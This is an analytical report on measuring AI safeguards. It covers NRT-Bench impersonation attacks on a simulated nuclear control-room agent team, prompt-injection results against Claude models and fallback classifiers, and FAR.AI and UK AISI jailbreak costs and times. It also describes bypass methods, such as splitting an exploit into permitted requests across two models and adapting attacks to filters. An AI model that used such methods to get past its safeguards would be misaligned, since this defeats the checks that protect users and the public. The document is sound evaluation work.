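Independent testers ran into this problem when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. The testing company Artificial Analysis counted the fallback answers as part of the product. Opus 4.8 provided these answers for about 8% of the tasks in the company's main index, and Fable 5 still ranked first.

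Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports results separately by which model answered. Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. These figures imply that Opus 4.8 was involved in about 15% of the tasks. But the article also reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The higher figure may refer to a different set of runs or include some kinds of refusal that the pass rates leave out.

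Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures moved it from second place to 94th. Opus 4.8 must have correctly answered about 38% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores were almost the same, 75.14% and 74.92%, because the safeguards rarely intervened in most subjects.

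Anthropic has since made the biology safeguards more selective, so the gap on GPQA Diamond may now be smaller. In June, customers could get either level of performance, depending on whether fallback was switched on.

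## Guardrails whose effect depends on the model behind them

SPLX's hardened system prompt helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5, so a guardrail that works well for one model may do much less for another. Lee and colleagues looked for the same effect in AI agents. Their benchmark, NRT-Bench (June 2026), puts the same ten guardrails around different models.

### A simulated control room

NRT-Bench simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant in text. Five AI agents run the plant: a senior operator with final authority, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator limited to minor actions, and a safety adviser who reviews the others' decisions. One model plays all five roles in each run. The attacker sends up to ten messages, posing, for example, as a regulator, a manager or an equipment supplier. After each message, the attacker gets a short summary of its effects and can adjust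 the next message.

The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, such as removing heat from the core and keeping the containment building intact. An attack succeeds if the plant loses any of them. The simulator calculates this from the plant's state, so the attack success rate doesn't depend on a judge's reading of the agents' text.

Lee and colleagues tested a system with ten optional guardrail layers. One checks the signatures on incoming messages, another requires a second agent to agree to major actions, and a third requires the agents to cite the procedure they are following. With all ten off, a fixed classifier still sorts every proposed action by the authority it needs, and a simulated human approver must agree to the most important ones. The results without the optional layers therefore come from a partly guarded system, not a bare model.

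The main experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The plant began either in normal operation or just before a small coolant leak. The safety adviser was either present or absent, and all ten layers were either on or off. Lee and colleagues ran 72 attack sessions per model in each of the eight combinations. The table shows how the attack success rate changed when they switched the guardrails on.

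| Setting | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, with adviser | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Normal operation, no adviser | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, with adviser | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Coolant leak, no adviser | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |
| All sessions | 27.1% → 20.2% | 36.4% → 38.5% |

Overall, the guardrails made GPT-5.4-mini more secure and Haiku slightly less secure. In normal operation with the adviser, attacks on Haiku succeeded 30 times as often as attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, although both models had the same guardrails.

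The results without guardrails predicted fairly well which model would do better with guardrails. GPT-5.4-mini led in three of the four settings without them and in all four with them. But the results predicted the size of the gap between the models poorly. In the first row, it grew from 15 points without guardrails to almost 42 with them.

### Why the same layers might help one model and not another

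Lee and colleagues suggest that the guardrails work only if the agents write in a form the guardrails can detect. For instance, a layer that checks for procedure citations can only check formal requests for an action. The researchers think Haiku wrote more of its harmful turns as ordinary prose, which the layers didn't detect, but they don't report how often this happened. This could explain guardrails that don't help Haiku, but not guardrails that make it less secure, since a layer that never acts should leave the attack success rate unchanged.

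Guardrails could also do harm by interfering with the right action. During the simulated leak, the operators have to authorise emergency cooling, and a guardrail that stops or delays the order could contribute to the plant losing a safety function. That might be why GPT-5.4-mini did worse with guardrails in the leak without an adviser. But the difference was only four sessions out of 72, and Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

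The safety adviser complicates the comparison because it is itself a model. When Lee and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4-mini with Haiku, they replaced the adviser too. In their logs, Haiku as adviser approved many requests from impostors that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed in the same role. With all ten layers on in normal operation, adding the adviser cut the attack success rate from 20.8% to 1.4% with GPT-5.4-mini but raised it from 33.3% to 43.1% with Haiku. An adviser that runs on the same model as the operators may also be fooled by the attacks that fooled them.

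In the other three comparisons, however, adding the adviser lowered Haiku's attack success rate by 5 to 11 points. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's from 23.6% to 40.3% in the leak without guardrails. Neither model was consistently a good or bad adviser.

### How much depends on one setting

Lee and colleagues' table doesn't support their claim that the direction of the guardrails' effect depends on the model and not on the configuration. For GPT-5.4-mini, the guardrails lowered the attack success rate in three settings and raised it in one. For Haiku, they raised it in two, lowered it in one and made no difference in the fourth.

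Haiku's overall increase of 2.1 points is also too small to count as evidence of harm. If the guardrails had no effect on Haiku, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 60% of the time. For GPT-5.4-mini's fall of 6.9 points, the figure is about 5%. These estimates treat every session as independent, but each attack strategy appears twice per setting, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

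Most of the contrast between the models comes from the first row of the table. In the other three settings combined, the guardrails lowered the attack success rate for both models, by 3.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.4 points for Haiku. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

The first row is harder to dismiss. With guardrails on, GPT-5.4-mini failed in one session and Haiku in 31, a gap far too large to be luck in a sample of 72. But Lee and colleagues ran each model with only one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and they say the largest effects need to be repeated with other seeds. The attacking model also wrote new attacks for each model it faced. Lee and colleagues call the attacks in this row identical, but they later explain that the rates reflect both a model's robustness and the attacker's luck against it. Some of the gap may therefore come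 from better attacks on Haiku.

### The same attacks replayed against four models

Lee and colleagues replayed the same messages from 149 recorded attack sessions against both models, so that the attacker's luck would not affect the comparison. They added two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

| Model | Sessions in which the attack succeeded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
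| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 17 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17 | 11.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 12.1% |

Haiku goes from clearly worse than GPT-5.4-mini to slightly better. Its lead means little, because it is only four sessions and chance could easily reverse it. The disappearance of its earlier deficit matters more, because that gap was well outside the margins of error. Across the main experiment, attacks succeeded 37.5% of the time against Haiku and 23.7% against GPT-5.4-mini.

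The ranking of the two models also reversed for particular types of attack. In the main experiment, attackers who posed as the plant manager succeeded against Haiku 50% of the time and against GPT-5.4-mini 24.2% of the time. In the replay, the same type of attack succeeded in one of 19 sessions against Haiku and five of 19 against GPT-5.4-mini. This makes it less likely that Haiku is generally more willing to obey a false claim of authority.

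Replayed messages are weaker because they can't respond to what the agents do. Attacks that build up gradually over a session lost the most effectiveness. They succeeded against Haiku 56.2% of the time in the main experiment but in none of 13 replayed sessions. Haiku may be especially vulnerable to an attacker who can adjust. Alternatively, the recorded attacks may work better against the other models, since some were written against one particular model, which Lee and colleagues don't name. They warn that this may bias the collection towards that model's weaknesses.

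The replay also can't confirm what the guardrails did. Each session ran with the same guardrail settings as when it was recorded, so no attack was run against a model both with and without guardrails. The replay doesn't include the setting that produced the 1.4% and 43.1% figures, because none of its sessions passed the filtering that produced the 149.

There is also faint evidence that guardrails help one model and not another. The published percentages imply that attacks succeeded against Gemma in 11 of 76 sessions without guardrails and 7 of 73 with them. For Qwen, the number rose from 7 of 76 without guardrails to 10 of 73 with them. Both changes are only a few sessions. A proper test would replay every attack against every model several times, with the guardrails on and off, and then repeat the test with an attacker who can respond.

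The four models' failures overlapped slightly more than independent failures would. Each model failed in only about a tenth of sessions, so if the failures were independent, about 9 sessions would be expected to beat more than one model, and 13 did. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' weaknesses barely overlap, since no session beat all four. But a count of zero was almost certain even with independent failures, because the expected number of such sessions was 0.02.

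Lee and colleagues suggest requiring a panel of several models to approve each action unanimously. In the replay, this would have stopped every attack, but they treat that result as a best case because a real attacker could adapt to the panel. The panel would also veto legitimate actions more often, which could be dangerous in an emergency.

A ranking from this benchmark holds only for the guardrails and attackers that produced it. GPT-5.4-mini did better in the main experiment, but the replay gives no reason to prefer either model.

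### One set of probes, four Claude models

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has better evidence of a guardrail that works unevenly across models, because the test was much larger. Gray Swan strengthened its automated attacker, Shade, by training it longer and on more varied attacks. Shade made 200 attempts in each of the same 40 coding scenarios as before. Anthropic reports the results with and without its prompt injection probes. All four models in the table had thinking switched on.

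| Model | Without probes | With probes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 1.2-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 4.4-fold |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 2.5-fold |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 5-fold |

Sonnet 5 looks by far the most secure without the probes, but adding them puts Fable 5.1 first and brings Opus 5 within three points of Sonnet 5. Anthropic doesn't explain why the probes helped Sonnet 5 so little. The few attacks that succeed against Sonnet 5 may also be the ones the probes are worst at detecting.

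The probes reduced the number of successful attempts much more than the number of vulnerable scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, Shade succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios without probes and in 36 with them. The probes would therefore do little to stop an attacker with 200 attempts, although Anthropic considers this test far more generous to the attacker than real conditions.

The classifiers that trigger fallback to another model were on throughout, so these aren't bare-model results either. Those classifiers account for much of Fable 5.1's high rate without probes.

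### Who answered when the attack succeeded

Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test came through a response from a fallback model. The table compares this test with the other injection tests in the card, all run without injection probes.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share on fallback | Successes on fallback | Successes on Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark of known attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |
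| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 95% | 9.77% of requests | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | about 64% | all | 0 of 2,826 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 | 8 |

In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) attributes 29 successful attacks, 21 of them on the fallback model, to the computer-use test, but that test had only two. The 29 come from the browser test, in which Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 simulated environments. In the article's summary, paddo also writes that every successful attack ran on the fallback model, which is true of the two coding tests but not of the other three.

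In the browser test, Claude Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and Claude Opus 5 in 5%. Of the 21 attacks that succeeded after a fallback, 20 were against Opus 4.8. Attacks therefore succeeded in roughly 17% of the attempts that Opus 4.8 took over, compared with about 2% for Opus 5 and under 1% when Fable 5.1 kept control. But with ten attempts per environment, the 20 successes could come from as few as two environments. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found them all in low-severity scenarios.

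paddo concludes that the classifier hands the riskiest-looking traffic to the least robust model, which makes the safety mechanism the weakest link in the product. Anthropic agrees in part. It attributes the gap between Fable 5.1 and the more robust models in the earlier coding test almost entirely to fallback, and says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Rerouted requests are not a random sample

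The table can't show whether fallback made any particular attack more likely to succeed. For that, one would need to know

effect of fallback = P(success | flagged, fallback model answers) − P(success | flagged, Fable 5.1 answers)

The earlier coding test gives 9.77% for the first term. The 0 of 369 result covers requests that the classifier didn't flag, so it isn't the second term. Nobody has published how often the flagged requests would have succeeded against Fable 5.1.

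The classifier flags the requests that look most like cyberattacks, so the requests left for Fable 5.1 may have contained clumsier attacks or attacks with less harmful goals. Fable 5.1 could therefore have a perfect record on those requests and still do no better than Opus 4.8 on the flagged ones.

An injection that starts to work may also trigger the fallback. The cyber safeguards monitor Fable 5.1's internal activity as well as what it reads. If an injection persuades the model to begin something harmful, the classifier may pass the conversation to Opus 4.8, which then completes the harmful task. The success would count against Opus 4.8, although Fable 5.1 had been fooled first. If this happens often, Fable 5.1's record of zero successful attacks is partly a result of how Anthropic assigns successes between the two models.

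Shade's practice on older Claude models could also favour Fable 5.1. The browser attacks have the same weakness, because Anthropic developed them by testing on Claude Opus 4.7.

The Gray Swan benchmark is weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that fallback from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8 makes no difference to how often attacks succeed. Fallback happened in about half of the coding runs and in under 10% of the others, but most successful attacks were in computer use. The success rate for fallback runs therefore comes mainly from tasks where attacks rarely work, while the rate for direct answers includes nearly all of the tasks that are harder to defend. Opus 4.8 could be less robust than Fable 5.1 on every type of task and still have the same overall rate. The fallback result, one success in 1,653, is also consistent with a true rate of more than 0.3%, over four times the rate for direct answers.

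There is more data on Fable 5 because it failed more often. Attacks succeeded in 1.13% of its fallback runs and 1.43% of its direct runs. These figures can't average to the 0.6% that Anthropic reports for a single attempt, so Anthropic must have calculated that rate differently, perhaps by giving every scenario equal weight.

Fallback is much rarer in ordinary use than in most of these tests, but an attack on a customer may itself trigger fallback.

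### Fallback compared with blocking

The published figures show what would have happened if the system had stopped every flagged request instead of passing it to the fallback model. None of the successes on fallback would have occurred, so Fable 5.1's attack success rate would have been zero in both coding tests, and successes in the browser test would have fallen from 29 to 8. This doesn't depend on how Fable 5.1 would have handled the flagged requests, because no model would have answered them.

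Blocking would interrupt legitimate work, and an attacker could stop the agent by planting text that triggers a block. Another option is to choose a different fallback model, though it isn't clear which one. Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the browser test, but the stronger Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts, and some of those attacks worked on Opus 5 itself rather than on its fallback. The newer Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reports for it.

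Anthropic's alignment tests also come close to comparing fallback with blocking. In these tests, an AI investigator leads the model through simulated scenarios and another model scores its behaviour. Fable 5.1 with fallback scored slightly worse overall than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. Anthropic says this is because the fallback models answer some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

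Mythos 5.1 also had guardrails in this comparison, although the card's summary calls it "Mythos 5.1 alone". According to the card's detailed account, it ran with every classifier except the cyber ones. The active classifiers could block a conversation but not hand it over. A blocked model has no chance to misbehave, so blocking may account for some of Mythos 5.1's advantage. On forbidden cyberattack requests, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Fable 5.1, which Anthropic attributes to the missing cyber classifiers.

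A worse alignment score doesn't necessarily mean more danger. Anthropic points out that the fallback models are less capable, so the help they agree to give is less useful to someone with harmful aims. It also says that scores this low mostly reflect willingness to give slight help. That argument is weaker for prompt injection, where the attacker may need the model to take only one simple action, such as sending a file to the wrong address.

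### The missing comparison

Anthropic could find the missing term by logging which requests the classifier would flag without acting on the flags. Fable 5.1 would then answer every request, and Anthropic could compare its attack success rate on the flagged requests with Opus 4.8's. A better test would choose at random, each time the classifier fires, whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8 continues from that point. The two groups of requests would then differ only by chance, and any attack that had already begun to work on Fable 5.1 would be equally likely to fall in either group. The attacker should practise equally on both models beforehand.

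An easier check would use data that Anthropic already has. If the classifier flagged only some of the attempts in a scenario, Anthropic could compare the flagged attempts with the unflagged ones. This would control for differences between tasks, but not for differences between attacks.

Anthropic now requires external evaluations to keep its blocking classifiers on, because it is tightening security as its models become more capable. This makes outside results more like what customers experience, but only Anthropic can currently measure the classifiers' effect by comparing results with and without them.

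## Attackers who adapt to the guardrails

Outside testers of Claude models now have to get past the classifiers as well as the model. Most published jailbreaks come from people who faced only the model, so these jailbreaks are a biased sample of the attacks that could threaten a deployed system. Someone attacking a bare model keeps only the attacks that defeat its refusals, whether or not they would also get past a filter.

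A tester who only has to defeat the bare model's refusals will usually stop at the easiest methods, which a filter may recognise. Attacks that beat both the refusals and the filter may be rare, and the tester has no reason to look for them. A long enough search of the bare model would still find them if the guardrail can only block inputs or outputs.

### Old attacks against new filters

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives success rates for five attacks with and without a pair of input filters. The table shows the lower and higher of two single-try results for each attack.

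| Attack | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 83–93% | 0% |
| B | 79–88% | 1–2% |
| C | 74–82% | 0% |
| D | 52–86% | 3–6% |
| E | 60–63% | 17–26% |

Attack E was among the weakest attacks without filters but by far the strongest with them. It succeeded 43% to 57% of the time when the attacker used every attempt the test allowed. A defender who followed Cisco's advice to prioritize the attacks that do best against a bare model would have focused on A, B and C, which the filters already stopped.

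Other attacks also survive a filter. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), an automated attacker that kept rewriting its request still succeeded more than half the time after the researchers added general-purpose safety classifiers, including one that checked both the request and the answer.

Testers find some attacks only when they target the whole system. McKenzie and colleagues found that conventional attacks never succeeded against one of their guarded systems on requests about catastrophic risks, but an attack they designed to beat its layers of defence one at a time succeeded 71% of the time. Testing with only the conventional attacks would have put the system's failure rate at zero.

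The bias also works in the other direction. In the bounty programme that Sharma and colleagues ran, the bare model looked much more secure against prompts written to get past their classifiers than against other jailbreaks.

### Static and adaptive tests

An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, which a static attack set cannot do. Researchers learned how much this matters from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture can make these programs mislabel it. Many published defences stopped the attacks known at the time, but in 2018 Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks around individual defences and broke most of those they examined. Tramèr and colleagues did the same with newer defences in 2020.

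In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in language models when they attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, including three detectors that screen prompts for attacks. Human attackers also beat the defences hundreds of times.

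Anthropic cites this work in its card for Fable 5.1 and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Anthropic's own prompt injection results support the warning. The table compares results from Gray Swan's benchmark of known attacks with results from the two versions of Shade, an automated attacker that tested the models on coding tasks. All three models had thinking on and no injection probes.

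| Model | Known attacks, one attempt | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 9.70% | 86.87% |

Opus 5 ranks second in the first test, first in the second and last in the third. The benchmark includes other kinds of task, so its rates aren't directly comparable with Shade's. But both versions of Shade attacked the same scenarios with the same number of attempts, so better training for the attacker was enough to raise the success rate against Opus 5 about 34-fold. Fallback accounts for some of the differences between models. In the earlier Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests to Opus 5, and fallback affected the Fable models more.

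Even Shade is only partly adaptive, because it is trained against older Claude models and doesn't change when it is tested on the new ones. An attacker who could train against Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Similarly, if Shade was trained without the injection probes in place, the large reduction they achieved may shrink once an attacker has trained against them.

In other respects, the test makes attacking easier than it is in practice. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment, and that each further attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them.

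### Attacking Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on

Prompt injection comes from a third party. To test for misuse by the user, Anthropic ran its own adaptive test and hired outside testers. Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were switched on throughout.

Anthropic's own test uses the attacker described earlier, a helpful-only model that acts as a human red-teamer, can make 400 calls, and learns when it has been blocked. Each task has a concrete goal, such as stealing data from a simulated victim or exploiting a known software flaw, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it.

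After eight runs per model, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic published the scores only in a chart, and older scores aren't comparable because it had removed two tasks and added seven since its previous report. Success in this test may be of little use to a criminal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described most of the tasks as simple and unrepresentative of real cyber work, and said it had seen no successful jailbreak of the production system on more realistic tasks.

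The outside testers had different tasks and budgets.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, four with a second model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code with known flaws | 24 scenarios | Fable 5.1 identified flaws but produced no working exploit |
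| Gray Swan, questions in chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |

A dual-use question is one whose answer could help either an attacker or a defender. In some of the code scenarios, Shade also got Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. The result for the 100 harmful questions is good but not conclusive, because even with no successes in 100 tries, the true success rate could be as high as about 3%.

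Trajectory Labs' result is the hardest to interpret. Its testers had to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities, and they reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one of them involved only finding and patching a flaw, which its policy permits. The other ten were the sessions described earlier, in which the testers split the work into permitted requests without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim.

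In three of the four sessions that led to a working exploit, a less capable model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 supplied. In the other session, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components, and the less capable model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target.

Whether these four sessions count as safeguard failures depends on what the weaker model could have done by itself. Anthropic expects that weaker models would achieve comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed nothing that an attacker needed, but it does not present this as a test result. Checking it would require the same testers to spend the same time on the same tasks with only the weaker model.

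The sessions also show a limit of testing one product at a time. Fable 5.1 alone produced no exploits, so its attack success rate on complete exploits was zero, but a person using two models obtained four. That result depended partly on the second model's guardrails, or lack of them, which Anthropic does not control.

Anthropic hired these testers and wrote the published summaries. The testers also had limited time. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours, just under two working weeks for one person, so its failure to find a universal jailbreak is consistent with that estimate.

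### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched on July 29, 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find one reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by an expert, sending several hundred thousand prompts in all.

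A combination counted as universal only if it passed the 75% threshold described earlier in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. According to The Cognitive Revolution, an answer counted as a success only if it complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal and covered points on a list written for that goal, so a reply with harmless general information would not count.

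| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

In its simplest form, the calculation divides the average cost of testing a combination, c, by the share of combinations that turn out to be universal jailbreaks, q:

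expected cost = c / q

For Grok 4.5, q is 6.3%, so an attacker would test about 16 combinations on average before finding a universal jailbreak. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average is about 56. Timm and colleagues' full method also corrects for combinations that largely duplicate each other.

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. Finding nothing in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with a true q of up to about 0.3%, which would mean testing at least about 330 combinations to find one that works. The limit depends partly on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If it had tried twice as many and still found nothing, the limit would roughly double, although the models would be no more secure. The limit also depends on what the developer charges for each request, so an expensive model gets a higher figure than an equally secure cheap one.

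A cost may still be a better guide to an attacker's prospects than a percentage. The search for a universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 cost $58, so almost anyone could afford to keep trying, even though only about one random combination in 16 was universal. Read as an attack success rate, one in 16 might sound fairly secure. A universal jailbreak is reusable, so after paying for the search the attacker can get answers to most questions in the domain at little extra cost. An attack success rate for single requests doesn't distinguish a reusable jailbreak from scattered successes that the attacker can't repeat.

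There is some evidence that random search predicts where a more skilled attacker will succeed. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of random and expert-guided combinations of techniques against Grok and Gemini in each of the five domains. The rank correlation was 0.93, so the expert-guided combinations generally succeeded more often in the domains where the random ones did. But both searches used the same 67 techniques, so the correlation provides no evidence about attackers with new techniques. It also provides no evidence about the two models that never failed.

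Results without any jailbreak were a much poorer guide. Some of FAR.AI's questions stated a malicious purpose, and others asked only for the technical knowledge. The Cognitive Revolution reports that the models refused almost all the openly malicious questions when FAR.AI asked them without a jailbreak. Under attack, getting answers to them was barely harder than getting answers to the purely technical questions.

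The scores are also specific to each model version. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other domain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none in any domain. The result for Opus 4.8 is reassuring for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 answers many of the requests that Fable's classifiers flag.

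### What the price leaves out

The leaderboard tests models with their shipped guardrails, but its attacks are static. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out methods that adapt an attack to the target's responses. They intend the test as a minimum standard and plan to cover such methods in later versions.

This omission could greatly change the price. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an automated adaptive attack produced universal jailbreaks for $330 against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and $210 against GPT-5's input classifier. The targets were older than the systems on the leaderboard, so these prices can't replace the $14,000 estimate. But they show that a much cheaper attack may exist even when random search is expensive.

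The attacks needed 660,000 and 800,000 queries. A provider that monitors accounts has a good chance of noticing that many queries, particularly if many of them trigger a classifier. An attack's cost in dollars doesn't reflect this chance of detection or the risk of losing an account. Gleave considers account bans a weak defense for now, because resellers sell replacement accounts cheaply, and suggests requiring a minimum deposit.

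The price also excludes skilled labour and the cost of building FAR.AI's software, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the figures as a measure of how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not as a market price. Expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks for Grok from 63 in 1,000 combinations to 385 in 500. The $58 figure is therefore probably too high for someone who already has the expertise.

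Another missing factor is how useful a jailbroken model's answers are. Some jailbreaks make a model less accurate, but studies disagree on how much. Gleave cites a study from ETH Zurich that found accuracy fell by up to 92% when researchers jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics questions. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. Gleave advises against relying on this loss of accuracy for safety.

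By August 3, less than a week after the launch, a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two strongest models, was public knowledge. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got the model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so this claim doesn't come from a rival of the leaderboard. The jailbreak confirms the leaderboard's own warning that a model may have a universal jailbreak even if the leaderboard's tests found none.

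### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike FAR.AI's price, this measure includes skilled labour. By December 2025 the institute had jailbroken every model it had tried, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers.

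One model took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on what the testers already know. Their methods also improve, so an unchanged model would probably take them less time now.

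Davies attributes the gains mainly to deliberate investment in safeguards, including separate classifiers and extra training. In a public competition with Gray Swan, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Models' scores on a science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. So buyers can't assume that a more capable model will be much more secure.

Investment also explains why the same model can be strong in one domain and weak in another. The institute took about five hours to break one model on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful topics. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. The Cognitive Revolution reports a similar pattern on FAR.AI's leaderboard, where Grok and Gemini resisted biological attacks much better than attacks involving chemical weapons or explosives.

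The institute also tested Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. At launch, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, and that outside red teams had found none on long tasks. But the institute had made progress towards one during a brief initial test, and its skilled testers might succeed with more time.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 went on general release on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government prohibited all foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone the same day.

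According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that it involved a jailbreak. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally alerted the Treasury Secretary.

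The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The Commerce Department withdrew them after tests confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing (James, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*). In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

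The suspension was consistent with the pre-release tests, which had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, while the Amazon researchers had found a narrow one. Anthropic had also warned at launch that it couldn't make the model completely resistant. But a customer who took "no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours" to mean trouble-free service would have been wrong within days. That customer needed to predict how the government would react to a minor bypass, which no red-team test measures.

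The 99% block rate reported earlier for Anthropic's new classifier is a static result, because it covers an attack that predates the classifier. It doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed after adapting the technique to the classifier. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

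The dispute was largely about severity, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 with four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, regardless of the other three criteria. The Amazon finding would probably score 0 if weaker models really could do everything it unlocked.

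Anthropic has an interest in a scale that rates such findings as harmless. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the draft but object that developers still grade jailbreaks of their own models, usually by rules that outsiders can't see. They point out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbid participants to disclose findings without consent. The lack of a publicly known jailbreak in these areas is therefore weak evidence that nobody has found one. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone report a finding and publish it after coordinating the timing with the company.

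### Covert tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and policy for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as deployed products. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack. Two gave information about making and detonating an explosive device intended to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid.

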